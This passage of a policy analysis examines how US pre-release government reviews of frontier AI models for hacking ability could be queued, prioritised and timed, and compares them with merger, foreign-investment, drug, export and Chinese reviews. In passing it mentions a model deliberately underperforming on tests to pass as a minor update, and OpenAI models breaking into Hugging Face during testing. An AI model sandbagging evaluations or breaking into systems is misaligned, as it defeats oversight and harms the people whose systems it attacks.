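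Models arrive in bunches, so developers wait almost two weeks even though the review teams are idle nearly a third of the time. A team with nothing to do in August can't use that time to review three models that arrive together in October.

The wait also grows much faster than the number of models:

| Models a year | Share of time two teams are busy | Average weeks to a result, two teams | Average weeks to a result, three teams |
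|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 50% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 36 | 69% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 42 | 81% | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 47 | 90% | 10.9 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 96% | 26.5 | 2.8 |

Going from 36 models a year to 47 adds less than a third to the work but almost triples the time. Teams that have fallen behind can catch up only when new models don't take up all their working time. At 36 models a year, two teams with a backlog of one average review need about three weeks to clear it. At 47, they need more than ten weeks, and more models will probably arrive before they finish.

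The definition of a covered model therefore has a large effect on the wait. If one team reviewed only new generations at the pace in the table, it could return results in about 2.8 weeks on average. Adding point releases would raise the average to about 5.5 weeks, and if the team had to review variants too, it could not keep up.

More predictable reviews would also help. If every review took exactly two weeks, two teams handling 36 models a year would return results in about 2.9 weeks on average instead of 3.8. If the models also arrived exactly ten days apart, none would wait, because two teams can start a new review every seven days.

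Real launches cluster. Meta introduced Muse Wonder one day before Google published its safety account of Gemini 4 Argon, and the British institute began testing GPT-6.2 Astra the day after Anthropic announced Fable 5.2. Some of this may be deliberate, since a developer has good reason to respond to a rival's new model. If the 36 models in the example always arrived two at a time, the average with two teams would rise to about 5.2 weeks.

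Averages also don't show how often the government would miss a deadline. In the original example, with random arrivals and varying review times, two teams would return 62% of results more than two weeks after submission. Three teams would still return 42% late, mostly because some reviews take longer than two weeks even when they start immediately. To meet a two-week deadline reliably, testing has to take much less than two weeks. If the average review took one week, two teams could return about 83% of results on time.

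These figures depend on the example's assumptions. Real review times probably vary less than the example assumes, since testers can drop a test that is taking too long, but launches may cluster more. The example also assumes that teams are interchangeable, but every review may need the same specialist who understands how to test for one kind of attack.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills Congress is considering that could add testers. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organizations to check models, which could add teams without the government having to hire them. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

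Embedded evaluators could start earlier and would already know the company's systems, but they can't easily help with another company's model. If the two teams in the example each served a fixed half of the developers, the average time to a result would rise from 3.8 weeks to 6.5, because one team could be idle while models waited for the other. Embedding would be worth the delay only if embedded teams worked much faster.

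### Who should go first

No published rule determines which model the government reviews first when several are waiting. Developers will plan their submissions around whatever rule officials use.

First come, first served is the easiest rule to check, but it favors companies that release often, because a developer with one model could wait behind three from OpenAI. It also rewards early filing. A company could submit an unfinished model to hold a place, continue training it, and replace it when its turn came. To prevent this, the government could assign places in the queue only once testers receive a working copy of the model the company intends to release. A company that trained the model further would lose its place. It should still be able to repair the model's safeguards without losing its place, since developers often repair safeguards until shortly before release.

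The government could instead review the most dangerous models first, so that defenders learn about them sooner. This would not reduce the average wait. If 12 of the 36 models in the example had priority and there were two teams, those 12 would wait about five days for a review to start, down from about 13, while the others would wait about 17. The leading developers would gain most, because their models are usually the most capable. A company just behind them would wait longer because its model was less dangerous, and might be tempted to exaggerate what the model could do. Rivals could not tell whether officials had ranked the models fairly, since the NSA's threshold is classified.

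Short reviews for minor updates reduce the average wait, partly because they can go first. Suppose one team receives a new model that needs three weeks and an update that needs one. If it reviews the update first, the results come after one and four weeks instead of three and four. The government saves even more time if it can test updates less. If half the models in the earlier example were updates that needed only one week of work on average, two teams would return results in about 2.1 weeks, slightly sooner than three teams giving every model a full review.

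It is hard to decide which updates count as minor. A company could give a major new model a small version number, or divide one large improvement into several small ones. Version numbers are a poor guide anyway, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were among the most capable models of their time. A short set of automated tests, run on every update before officials choose the track, would be harder to manipulate, although a model that deliberately underperformed might still pass as a minor update. The rule would also favor established developers, because a company's first frontier model has no predecessor to be compared with.

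Letting developers reserve review slots months ahead would spread out the work and allow companies to plan launches around a known date. But developers often miss their own dates, as OpenAI did with Astra and Google did with Gemini 3.5 Pro, and an unused slot wastes a review team's time unless another model is ready to take it. A large company might also book more slots than it needed, for flexibility or to keep rivals out. Officials could limit each company to one booking at a time, make it give up the slot if it could not deliver the model by a set date, and keep some slots for smaller developers. They would have to keep the calendar confidential, because a booking would tell competitors roughly when a new model was coming.

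If officials had to adopt one rule now, first come, first served would probably be the safest. A model's place in line would depend on when its developer delivered a working version, and updates that passed the automated tests would have a separate short track. Developers could check that officials followed the rule without seeing classified results, and officials would have less room to favor a company. Officials would still need an exception for emergencies, such as a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. They could record each use of the exception and tell the companies that had to wait, so that it didn't become a way to reward friends.

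## What a delay costs and what it buys

A government review delays a release only if it lasts longer than the work the developer still has to do. In the weeks before a launch, the company is usually still attacking its own safeguards, preparing its servers and writing its safety report. If the government tests the model during those weeks,

added delay = the larger of zero and (review time − remaining preparation time).

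Suppose a developer has three weeks of work left when it hands over the model to the government. A 14-day review adds no delay, because the government finishes a week before the developer does. A 30-day review adds nine days, and a 90-day review adds 69. The delays are longer if the developer hands over the model with only a week of work left.

| Review time | Added delay with 21 days of preparation left | Added delay with 7 days left |
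|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 9 days | 23 days |
| 90 days | 69 days | 83 days |

Sacks's claim that a 30-day review need not delay releases holds only if a company has at least 30 days of work left before release. OpenAI had about two weeks of planned testing left when it began the GPT-5.6 preview, and officials have since asked for models as close to release as possible.

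Review time in the formula includes any wait for an available team of testers. The formula assumes that the company can keep working on the model while the government has it. Nolan understood the August framework to stop employees from using a model under review. If it does, some of the preparation has to wait, and the delay gets closer to the full length of the review. It is harder to decide whether repairs count as part of the delay. A flaw that takes ten days to fix may push the release back ten days, but a careful company would have wanted to fix it anyway.

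### What a week is worth to the developer

Dean Ball's argument against delay is that a developer has only a few months to recover much of a model's training cost. Ball wrote, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) reposted on June 26, that profit margins shrink once competitors appear, so every week of delay uses up part of this "narrow window".

Release dates support his claim about how short the window is. OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 came 28 to 56 days apart, according to *GPT-5.6 Release Preview* (2026). The average gap is 49 days when the general releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are included. A nine-day delay is almost a fifth of that gap, and a 69-day delay is longer than the gap itself. Rivals can overtake a model even sooner. In late 2025, four companies each released what they called their most powerful model within a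 25-day period, according to Green's *The Governance Crisis*.

But a delay shortens a model's lead only if its rivals wait less. If the government held every frontier model for nine days, each would be released nine days late and overtaken nine days late. Its developer would have the same time in the lead but receive the money nine days later. Ball's argument is strongest when one company's review takes much longer than another's, or when a competitor faces no review.

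Fable 5 shows how unequally delays can affect competing companies. Anthropic released it on June 9, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9. By the end of July, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 beat Fable on an index of coding ability at less than half the cost. Export controls had kept Fable off the market for 19 of the 30 days between the two launches, so Anthropic had about 11 days to sell it before GPT-5.6 came out. It would have had 17 if the government had restricted neither company and OpenAI had launched on June 26. The delay to GPT-5.6 therefore restored some of the lead Anthropic had lost, but not the 19 days of sales.

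A lost week is harder to price. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI spent $34 billion last year, according to the news site The Monexus (2026). That is about $650 million a week, but it covers everything the company does. OpenAI can also keep selling its older models while a new one waits, so a delay costs it only the extra profit the new model would have brought in. To illustrate with made-up figures, if a company would earn a profit of $500 million a week with the new model and $400 million without it, a nine-day delay would cost about $130 million, not the full $640 million it would have earned in that time. Testing Ball's claim properly would require revenue and training costs for individual models.

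In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried less about short delays than about delays that often last months. He expected the first few weeks to be "mostly 'free'", because other work takes up that time anyway, and he thought a little extra time could help because many releases feel rushed. He still called the government's approach "maximally terrible", because officials were deciding case by case, in secret, who could have the model.

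Ball and Mowshowitz disagree less than they seem to, because they are describing different weeks. Mowshowitz treats a delay as free while the company is still preparing the release, and Ball counts the cost from when the model is ready to sell. A 14-day review that starts with three weeks of preparation left would end before any sales are lost. A 90-day review starting at the same time would cost the company more than two months of sales on either view.

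### Customers and smaller developers

Customers can plan around a wait if they know how long it will be, but in June they didn't. Fable's users lost access without warning on a Friday evening. In late June, Mowshowitz cited a prediction market that gave a 14% chance of the government lifting its ban on foreign users by June 30, the day Commerce lifted the controls. OpenAI's customers knew only that GPT-5.6 would be generally available "in the coming weeks" (company announcement, quoted in Willison, 2026). A business choosing a model for a new product could reasonably have picked a weaker one that was certain to be available.

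Preview customers gain from the same delay. About 20 companies had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before everyone else, and could use the time to build products as well as fix their security. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described this as a shift of power from technology companies to the government. A two-week lead is a modest advantage in most businesses, but a lead of several months could decide which company sells a new product first. OpenAI did not want the arrangement to become "the long-term default", according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

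Customers abroad had no access to the preview. Ball pointed out that companies are building $100 billion data centers assuming they can sell AI services to almost the whole world, and that they could not pay for those data centers by serving "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access".

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argued that the June controls had already damaged foreign customers' trust. The day after Commerce's letter, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, and advertised access without borders. A Japanese developer, Sakana, promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser called these releases responses to the American action. The advertising may have been a response, but frontier models take a long time to train, so the models must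 have been nearly finished already.

They also reported that Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had grown from less than 2% of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the June controls, and low prices probably explain more of it than American policy does. The controls gave foreign buyers another reason to switch, but a routine two-week review with a known end date would give them a much weaker one because it would not take away a product they already used.

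A delay of the same length hurts a smaller developer more. OpenAI can sell its other models while its newest one waits, but a company with only one competitive model may have little other income. A smaller developer also has fewer people to answer the government's questions. The August framework reportedly leaves out many less advanced companies, which spares them the delay. But Stan thought established companies had an advantage because they knew the secret rules, and a company that later became advanced enough to be reviewed would have to learn those rules while its first frontier model waited.

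### How regulation delayed models in Europe

Europe has a longer record of how regulation affects release dates. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It tracked when each model reached the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and found that 11% of releases reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

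There were 68 such cases. The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56 of them, or about four in five. The regulation was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, though the parts that apply to these models had been in force for only ten months of the period.

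A model that arrived a week late and one that never arrived are counted the same in the percentages, so they do not show how long a typical delay was. The UK never waited for the world's top-ranked model, and the EU waited only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. European software developers could build on that model from the same day as American ones.

Markeviciute (2026) reported in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, wanted policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules. That seems fair, but the study is only indirect evidence about an American review. The European delays came mostly from uncertainty over how an existing law applied, and no agency was testing the models before release. A company unsure about Europe could also launch in the United States first,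 while a review in its home market can delay the launch everywhere.

Late releases in Europe generally became rarer. GovAI suggested that clearer guidance from regulators may be one reason, along with companies' growing experience and commercial motives. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the EU or UK. But by then some of the most capable models were going only to selected organizations. GovAI concluded that American national security policy might now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

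### The lead over Chinese models

Chinese developers do not have to wait for an American review, so each day of delay gives them a day to catch up. How much that matters depends on how far behind they are. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the gap on an index of general ability. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April, and DeepSeek published its own estimate of the gap, which the think tank CFR reported. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap only in hacking, using two Chinese models.

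| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models behind closed ones since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, in CFR | DeepSeek V4 behind the frontier | About 3 to 6 months |
| AISI | Open-weight models behind closed ones at hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

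Some measures make the gap look much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record, but a percentage like this can't be converted into months. On Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 and Alibaba's 1,449, according to a Stanford report summarized in Asym Intel's *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026). On the usual scale for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's model about 58% of the time. Two models this close in conversation can still differ widely on difficult work.

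The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it could not produce the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The American review is about hacking, so the hacking results are more relevant to it, but a customer who wants a website may care only about the coding results.

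If the lead is seven months, a nine-day delay uses up about 4% of it and a 69-day delay about a third. If the lead is four months, the same delays use up about 7% and 57%. Mowshowitz put the lead at nine months, subtracted a two-month delay and thought the remaining seven months were enough.

The loss also happens only once if reviews stay the same length. If every American release comes nine days late, Chinese models are nine days closer to the best public American model, but later releases don't bring them any closer. Andrew Curran, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quoted, warned that staggered American releases would let Chinese developers start closing the gap immediately. The first delay would narrow the gap, but Chinese developers would keep gaining only if the delays grew longer or their own progress was faster.

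A delay may also slow some Chinese developers. They have trained models partly on answers from more capable American ones, a technique called distillation, and they cannot easily do this before a model is on sale. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that stronger defenses against distillation had helped put Z.ai's next flagship model behind schedule. A US rule that took effect on November 19 also restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in foreign data centers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

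These measures could easily outweigh the effect of a two-week review, but they may not hold back every Chinese developer. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counted dozens of companies with competitive models, so trouble at one or two would not stop China from competing. The food delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

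China also reviews models before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser noted that every public AI service there needs a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator, and that more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The Chinese review includes political content controls and is a poor example of how to test hacking ability. But its existence weakens the argument that any American review would give the market to competitors who face no review.

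### What defenders gain

Delaying release also gives defenders with early access a head start. Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos, which began on April 7, is the best test of this so far. Anthropic backed it with up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to Asym Intel. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency later got access too.

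The model had found thousands of unknown flaws, but someone still has to confirm each one, write and test a fix, and get users to install it. Crediting a repair to the preview would require evidence that a partner found the flaw with the model and that users had the fix before the model's general release. There is good evidence that preview partners had extra time to patch, but much weaker evidence that they finished in that time.

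The head start was also shorter than the nine weeks between the start of the preview and Fable 5's public release, because one company's delay protects defenders only until another company releases a similar model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days into the preview, and tests later showed it to be almost level with Mythos. An attacker who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards did not have to wait for Anthropic's model.

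Open-weight models set a later and firmer limit on how long a delay can help defenders, because attackers can remove the models' safeguards and nobody can withdraw the models once they are released. They trail the frontier by four to seven months, which AISI described as time for defenders to prepare. Kimi K3 already completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. AISI also found that such attacks are getting cheap. A long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with an older Claude model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

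Holding back an American model does little to postpone the day when open-weight models catch up with it. Defenders gain more time by getting the model earlier. If a hospital receives it in May instead of June, it has an extra month to prepare, whether or not the general release date changes. A later general release protects people from misuse of the American model itself, but it also keeps the model from every hospital, bank and utility without preview access. The delay is most useful when many defenders already have access and know what to do with it.

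Better safeguards are a second benefit, and the 2026 evidence for them is stronger. OpenAI fixed jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its general release, and Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5. Both companies did much of this work themselves, so the review's contribution is limited to problems they would otherwise have missed or left until after launch. The Fable 5 filter comes closest to meeting that standard, because the government's action forced Anthropic to build it before selling the model again. Customers have faced extra interruptions from the filter since the delay ended.

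The government also gets a warning. Once officials have seen what a model can do, they can repair their own networks, alert the operators of power grids and prepare for more attacks. As with patching, the benefit depends on when the government first gets access. OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials about six weeks before its general release, and most of that time did not delay the launch. A review that begins early can therefore provide most of the warning without delaying the developer much, as long as officials act on what they learn.

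### Models inside the company

A developer can keep training its next model during a release review, as OpenAI could while GPT-5.6 waited for approval. Curran concluded that the gap between what the public can use and what the companies have internally "will steadily widen". Mowshowitz expected a fixed delay instead. If reviews delay every model by nine days, the public is nine days further behind the company's internal models, and the added lag grows only if the reviews get longer.

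If models improve twice as much in a month as they used to, a one-month delay leaves the public twice as far behind. CFR suggested that American companies may already be using AI to develop their next models faster, and they can use unreleased models for this. At OpenAI's recent pace of one major release every seven weeks, the company would usually have a newer model ready before a 69-day delay on the previous one ended.

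A review can still slow development indirectly. The lost revenue Ball describes would have paid for some of the next training run, and the staff who answer officials' questions have less time for research. On the other hand, a company that cannot yet sell a model can use for development some of the computing power it would have needed to serve customers. The June export controls had a more direct effect because they covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading developers as high as 70%. Many of those people may be US citizens or permanent residents whom such a rule would not affect, but losing even a minority of its engineers could set a company back more than a two-week wait would.

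The wider gap between internal use and public release also harms safety, because outside researchers learn about new abilities later, while the company's staff and AI agents are already using them. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested, so a later release date would not have prevented the attack.

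## How other government reviews keep to a deadline

Two weeks would be a short deadline by the standards of other government reviews. American officials usually have 30 days for a first look at a merger, 30 to 45 days for a foreign investment, and at least six months for a new drug. These reviews have existed for decades, and their rules cover what the June order on AI models leaves open, such as what starts the review period and what happens if it ends before the review is finished. China has a newer system for registering generative AI services before the public can use them.

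| Review | Clock start | Time limit | What stops or restarts the clock | Default if time runs out | Who pays | Recent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | Complete filing | Usually 30 days, and 30 more after a second request | Second request; withdrawing and refiling | Companies may merge | Companies, by size of deal | About 98% of deals avoided a second request in fiscal 2025 |
| Foreign investment, short declaration | Officials accept the filing | 30 days | Government shutdown | No automatic clearance | No fee | 66% cleared in 2025 |
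| Foreign investment, full notice | Officials accept the filing | 45 days, plus 45 for an investigation | Shutdown; withdrawing and refiling | No automatic clearance | Companies, up to $300,000 | 25% withdrawn and refiled in 2025 |
| New drugs | End of a 60-day completeness check | 6 or 10 months | Major new data can extend it | No sale without approval | Companies, about $4.3 million per full application in fiscal 2025 | 95% and 93% on time for fiscal 2024 |
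| Export licenses | Registration of the application | 90 days | Checks on foreign buyers; talks with other governments | No automatic license | No fee | 62 days on average in 2025 |
| Chinese AI services | Filing with regulators | No overall limit known | Unknown | No public launch | Unknown | 446 services registered in 2025 |

### Mergers

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must report large mergers to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait before closing the deal. The wait is usually 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their stock. If officials take no action in that time, the companies may merge without their approval.

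The FTC counted 2,006 reported deals in fiscal year 2025. The law firm A&O Shearman, using a narrower count of 1,944, reported that officials opened a preliminary investigation into 189 and made a "second request" for information in 41. A second request keeps the companies from merging until they have handed over the documents and waited, normally for another 30 days. About 98% of deals avoided a second request, so officials could concentrate on the rest. Officials can also end the wait early for harmless deals, a practice they resumed in February 2025, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back*.

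If officials need only a little more time, the buyer can withdraw its filing and resubmit it within two business days, which starts a new 30-day waiting period without a second fee. The companies then wait about 60 days in total, although the officials have formally met a 30-day deadline. Companies often accept the extra month because a second request can take most of a year, though the law firm Akin found that these investigations were getting shorter in 2026.

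A much larger share of AI models than of mergers would probably need the longer review. Most mergers are harmless, but a covered model has already passed a threshold for advanced hacking ability. Merger officials also work mainly from documents about companies that change little in a month, while a developer may still be changing its model's safeguards in the week before launch. If officials let a harmful merger through, they can sue to break it up later. Such lawsuits are slow and difficult, but the usual harm from a merger, higher prices, builds up over years, whereas criminals could use a model the day it is released.

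### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is closer to the AI review. It judges risks to national security, several agencies have to agree, and most filings are voluntary. The Treasury chairs the committee and also helped design the AI review. A company may skip a voluntary filing, but the committee can then open its own review, even after the deal closes.

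Companies can file either a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice gets a 45-day review. Officials can then open a 45-day investigation and, in extraordinary circumstances, extend it by 15 days. If the committee refers the deal to the president, he has another 15 days to decide.

The review period starts when officials accept a filing, which can be some days after the company sends it. CFIUS reported that in 2025 acceptance took an average of 6.87 days for declarations and 3.44 business days for notices. Companies filing notices had already waited an average of 5.35 business days for comments on a draft.

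CFIUS may answer a declaration within 30 days without deciding whether to clear the deal. In 2025, it cleared 92 of 140 declarations, asked for a full notice in 36 cases, and said in 11 that it could not reach a conclusion. About a third of the companies therefore spent a month on the shorter process without getting clearance.

The deadlines also seem to determine how long cases take. Declarations took 30.1 days on average, and notices that ended in the first review took 45.4. These averages are slightly over the limits because a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next business day. Since the averages are so close to the limits, very few cases can have finished early. An AI review with a 30-day limit could also take 30 days for nearly every model, including those that testers understood after ten days.

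The official averages understate the full wait because, as the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) pointed out, they count only the days when the legal clock was running. CFIUS stops the clock during government shutdowns, and lapses in funding in late 2025 and early 2026 suspended deadlines for more than 120 days in total. The shutdown that began on October 1 lasted 43 days, so a company that expected an answer in one week would have waited about seven.

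Withdrawing and refiling a notice adds more time. The new filing resets the deadline, so officials can keep negotiating without missing it. Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of them. The refiled notices were 25% of the total, up from 20% in 2024 and 18% in 2023, according to Clifford Chance. Nearly all the withdrawals came after an investigation had begun.

This makes it hard to judge the committee's claim that it cleared 67% of transactions in the first 30 or 45 days. Its tables suggest that only about 180 of the 347 filings, or 52%, were cleared at that stage. The committee must have counted differently to get 67%, perhaps by treating repeated filings as a single deal.

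Companies accept the process partly because clearance protects them. Under the "safe harbor" that a cleared deal gets, neither the committee nor the president will reopen the case unless, for example, a company gave false information or broke its promises. Anthropic's earlier testing with the government gave it no such protection against the is-informed letter in June.

A safe harbor makes more sense for an investment than for a model. The facts about who owns a company usually stay the same after officials review them, but people can discover new ways to misuse a model after its release. Buyers and sellers can also leave their closing date open for a few months, while an AI developer can rarely delay a release that long.

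### New drugs

Drugmakers pay for much of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) work reviewing their products. Congress created the fees in 1992 and renews them every five years. American Action Forum's *Primer* describes a negotiated agreement that pairs the fees with performance goals and public reporting. In fiscal 2025 the fee for a full application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. Three such fees would exceed the reported annual budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

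The FDA first takes up to 60 days to check whether an application is complete enough to review. For most new drugs, the review period starts only after that. The agency aims to decide within six months on priority drugs, which may offer a major improvement in treatment, and within ten months on the rest. Companies therefore wait about eight or twelve months after applying.

The agency aims to meet these limits 90% of the time. For applications from fiscal 2024, FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* reports that 38 of 40 priority decisions and 27 of 29 standard ones were on time, with four standard applications still pending within their limits. The FDA can meet a deadline without approving an application, by telling the company what is wrong with it. It approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in the first round.

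Fees can pay for reviewers but don't guarantee that the FDA will keep them, and staff losses have since made its deadlines harder to meet. The investment bank RBC found that the agency missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, up from an earlier average of 4%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs a year later.

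AI testers start with less evidence and fewer experts than drug reviewers do. By the time a company applies to sell a drug, it has usually spent years running trials whose design it discussed with the FDA. The agency employs specialists in established fields such as statistics and toxicology. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and developers compete to hire them.

A drug also stays the same while officials study it. If the maker later wants to change how it produces the drug, it files a supplement. When the change needs approval in advance, the FDA aims to decide within four months. The agency received 3,454 manufacturing supplements in fiscal 2025, compared with 75 applications for the main category of new drugs. A four-month wait for each AI update would be more than twice the average gap between OpenAI's recent main releases.

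### Fast vouchers for drugs

In June 2025 the FDA announced a faster review for drugs that served national priorities, such as low prices or domestic manufacturing. A company with a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher could get a decision in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. The agency announced the program's first approval on December 9, less than eight weeks after it awarded the first vouchers, according to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*.

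Much of the work happened before the official review period began. The FDA required companies to submit their manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days before the final application, so even a two-month review could take four months from the first submission. The agency reviewed material as it came in, and companies had to answer questions promptly. It could also extend the review if the data were incomplete or the trial results ambiguous.

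The program did speed up some approvals. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, wrote that 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. The vouchers may not be the only reason. One of the approved drugs, for pancreatic cancer, took as long as breakthrough cancer treatments typically do, and the FDA already had faster procedures for those.

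Some FDA veterans disliked the pace. Peter Stein, who used to run the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Critics also suspected that companies got vouchers for meeting President Trump's demands, such as offering lower prices. Scientists in the usual FDA center still made the final decision, but a council of senior officials discussed each case with them.

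The program depended heavily on Marty Makary, the commissioner who started it. McGovern cited a Reuters report in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the program and had awarded no new vouchers since he left in May. The health department replied that the pilot was continuing. According to the same report, career scientists have taken back control of the timing for the nine drugs still in the pilot.

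The AI reviews in June and July also moved quickly while senior officials gave them unusual attention. The voucher program suggests that such reviews may slow down once those officials leave, though it is only one example, and the FDA lost many other staff in the same period.

### Decisions made just before a deadline

The best evidence on whether deadlines change decisions also comes from the FDA. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues examined drug approvals before and after the 1992 law. Harvard Magazine summarized their first study, which appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. From 1993 to 2004, the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a new drug in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review. It was 2.7 times as likely to approve one in those two months as in the two months after the deadline. The researchers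 found no such clustering of approvals in the four decades before the law.

Drugs approved in the two months before the deadline were about three times as likely to later leave the market as drugs approved at other times. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the study and prepared a rebuttal. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later found again that approvals clustered before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems, including market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

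The drugs themselves may explain some of the safety problems. If reviewers approve easy cases early, the drugs left near the deadline will be harder to judge and perhaps riskier, however carefully the staff work. The researchers could not assign deadlines at random to rule this out. Differences between drugs are harder to use as an explanation for the cluster of approvals near the deadline, because it appeared only after the deadlines were introduced. There is therefore strong evidence that deadlines change when officials decide, but weaker evidence that they make the decisions worse. The safety problems alone also do not show whether the deadlines were a mistake, because some patients got useful drugs sooner.

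Officials who are short of time can also turn down applications more often. RBC found that letters turning down applications in their current form rose to 15% of decisions in the same quarter that missed deadlines rose to 11%. FDA staff can send such a letter and ask for more data, but the AI order gives reviewers no equivalent power.

### AI registration in China

Chinese regulators require companies to register generative AI services before public launch if the services could influence public opinion or mobilize people, a category that covers most public chatbots. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, the company registers its algorithm with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and its service with the regulator's provincial office. It must also complete a security assessment.

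Companies that build an app on someone else's registered model do not need to go through the national process again, according to Digital Policy Alert. They register with a local office instead. Services already on the market must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

Chinese regulators register a large number of generative AI services. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 services by the end of 2025, including 446 added that year, along with 435 apps that used registered models. Digital Policy Alert counted 796 services by February 28, 2026, and its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports another 72 added in March and April.

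China registered about 37 generative AI services a month in 2025, roughly 15 times the rate at which the four leading American developers produced models in 2026 that might need a review. The totals include only completed registrations, so they do not show how long companies waited or how many gave up. Chinese rules give the regulator 30 working days to process an algorithm filing once the documents are complete. The measures on generative AI set no similar limit for the second filing, and reliable figures for how long approval takes are not available.

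Provincial offices can share the work because much of it is checking for banned content, which officials can do with prepared questions. The United States could not spread tests of hacking ability across local offices in the same way.

### Export licenses

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the most relevant record because it administers the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. Under its regulations, as quoted in a bill before the U.S. Congress, each license application should be "resolved or referred to the President" within 90 days of registration.

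The bureau sends many applications to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to respond. A department that misses this deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to committees of increasingly senior officials and can eventually reach the president. The exporter does not get a license by default if the 90 days pass without a decision.

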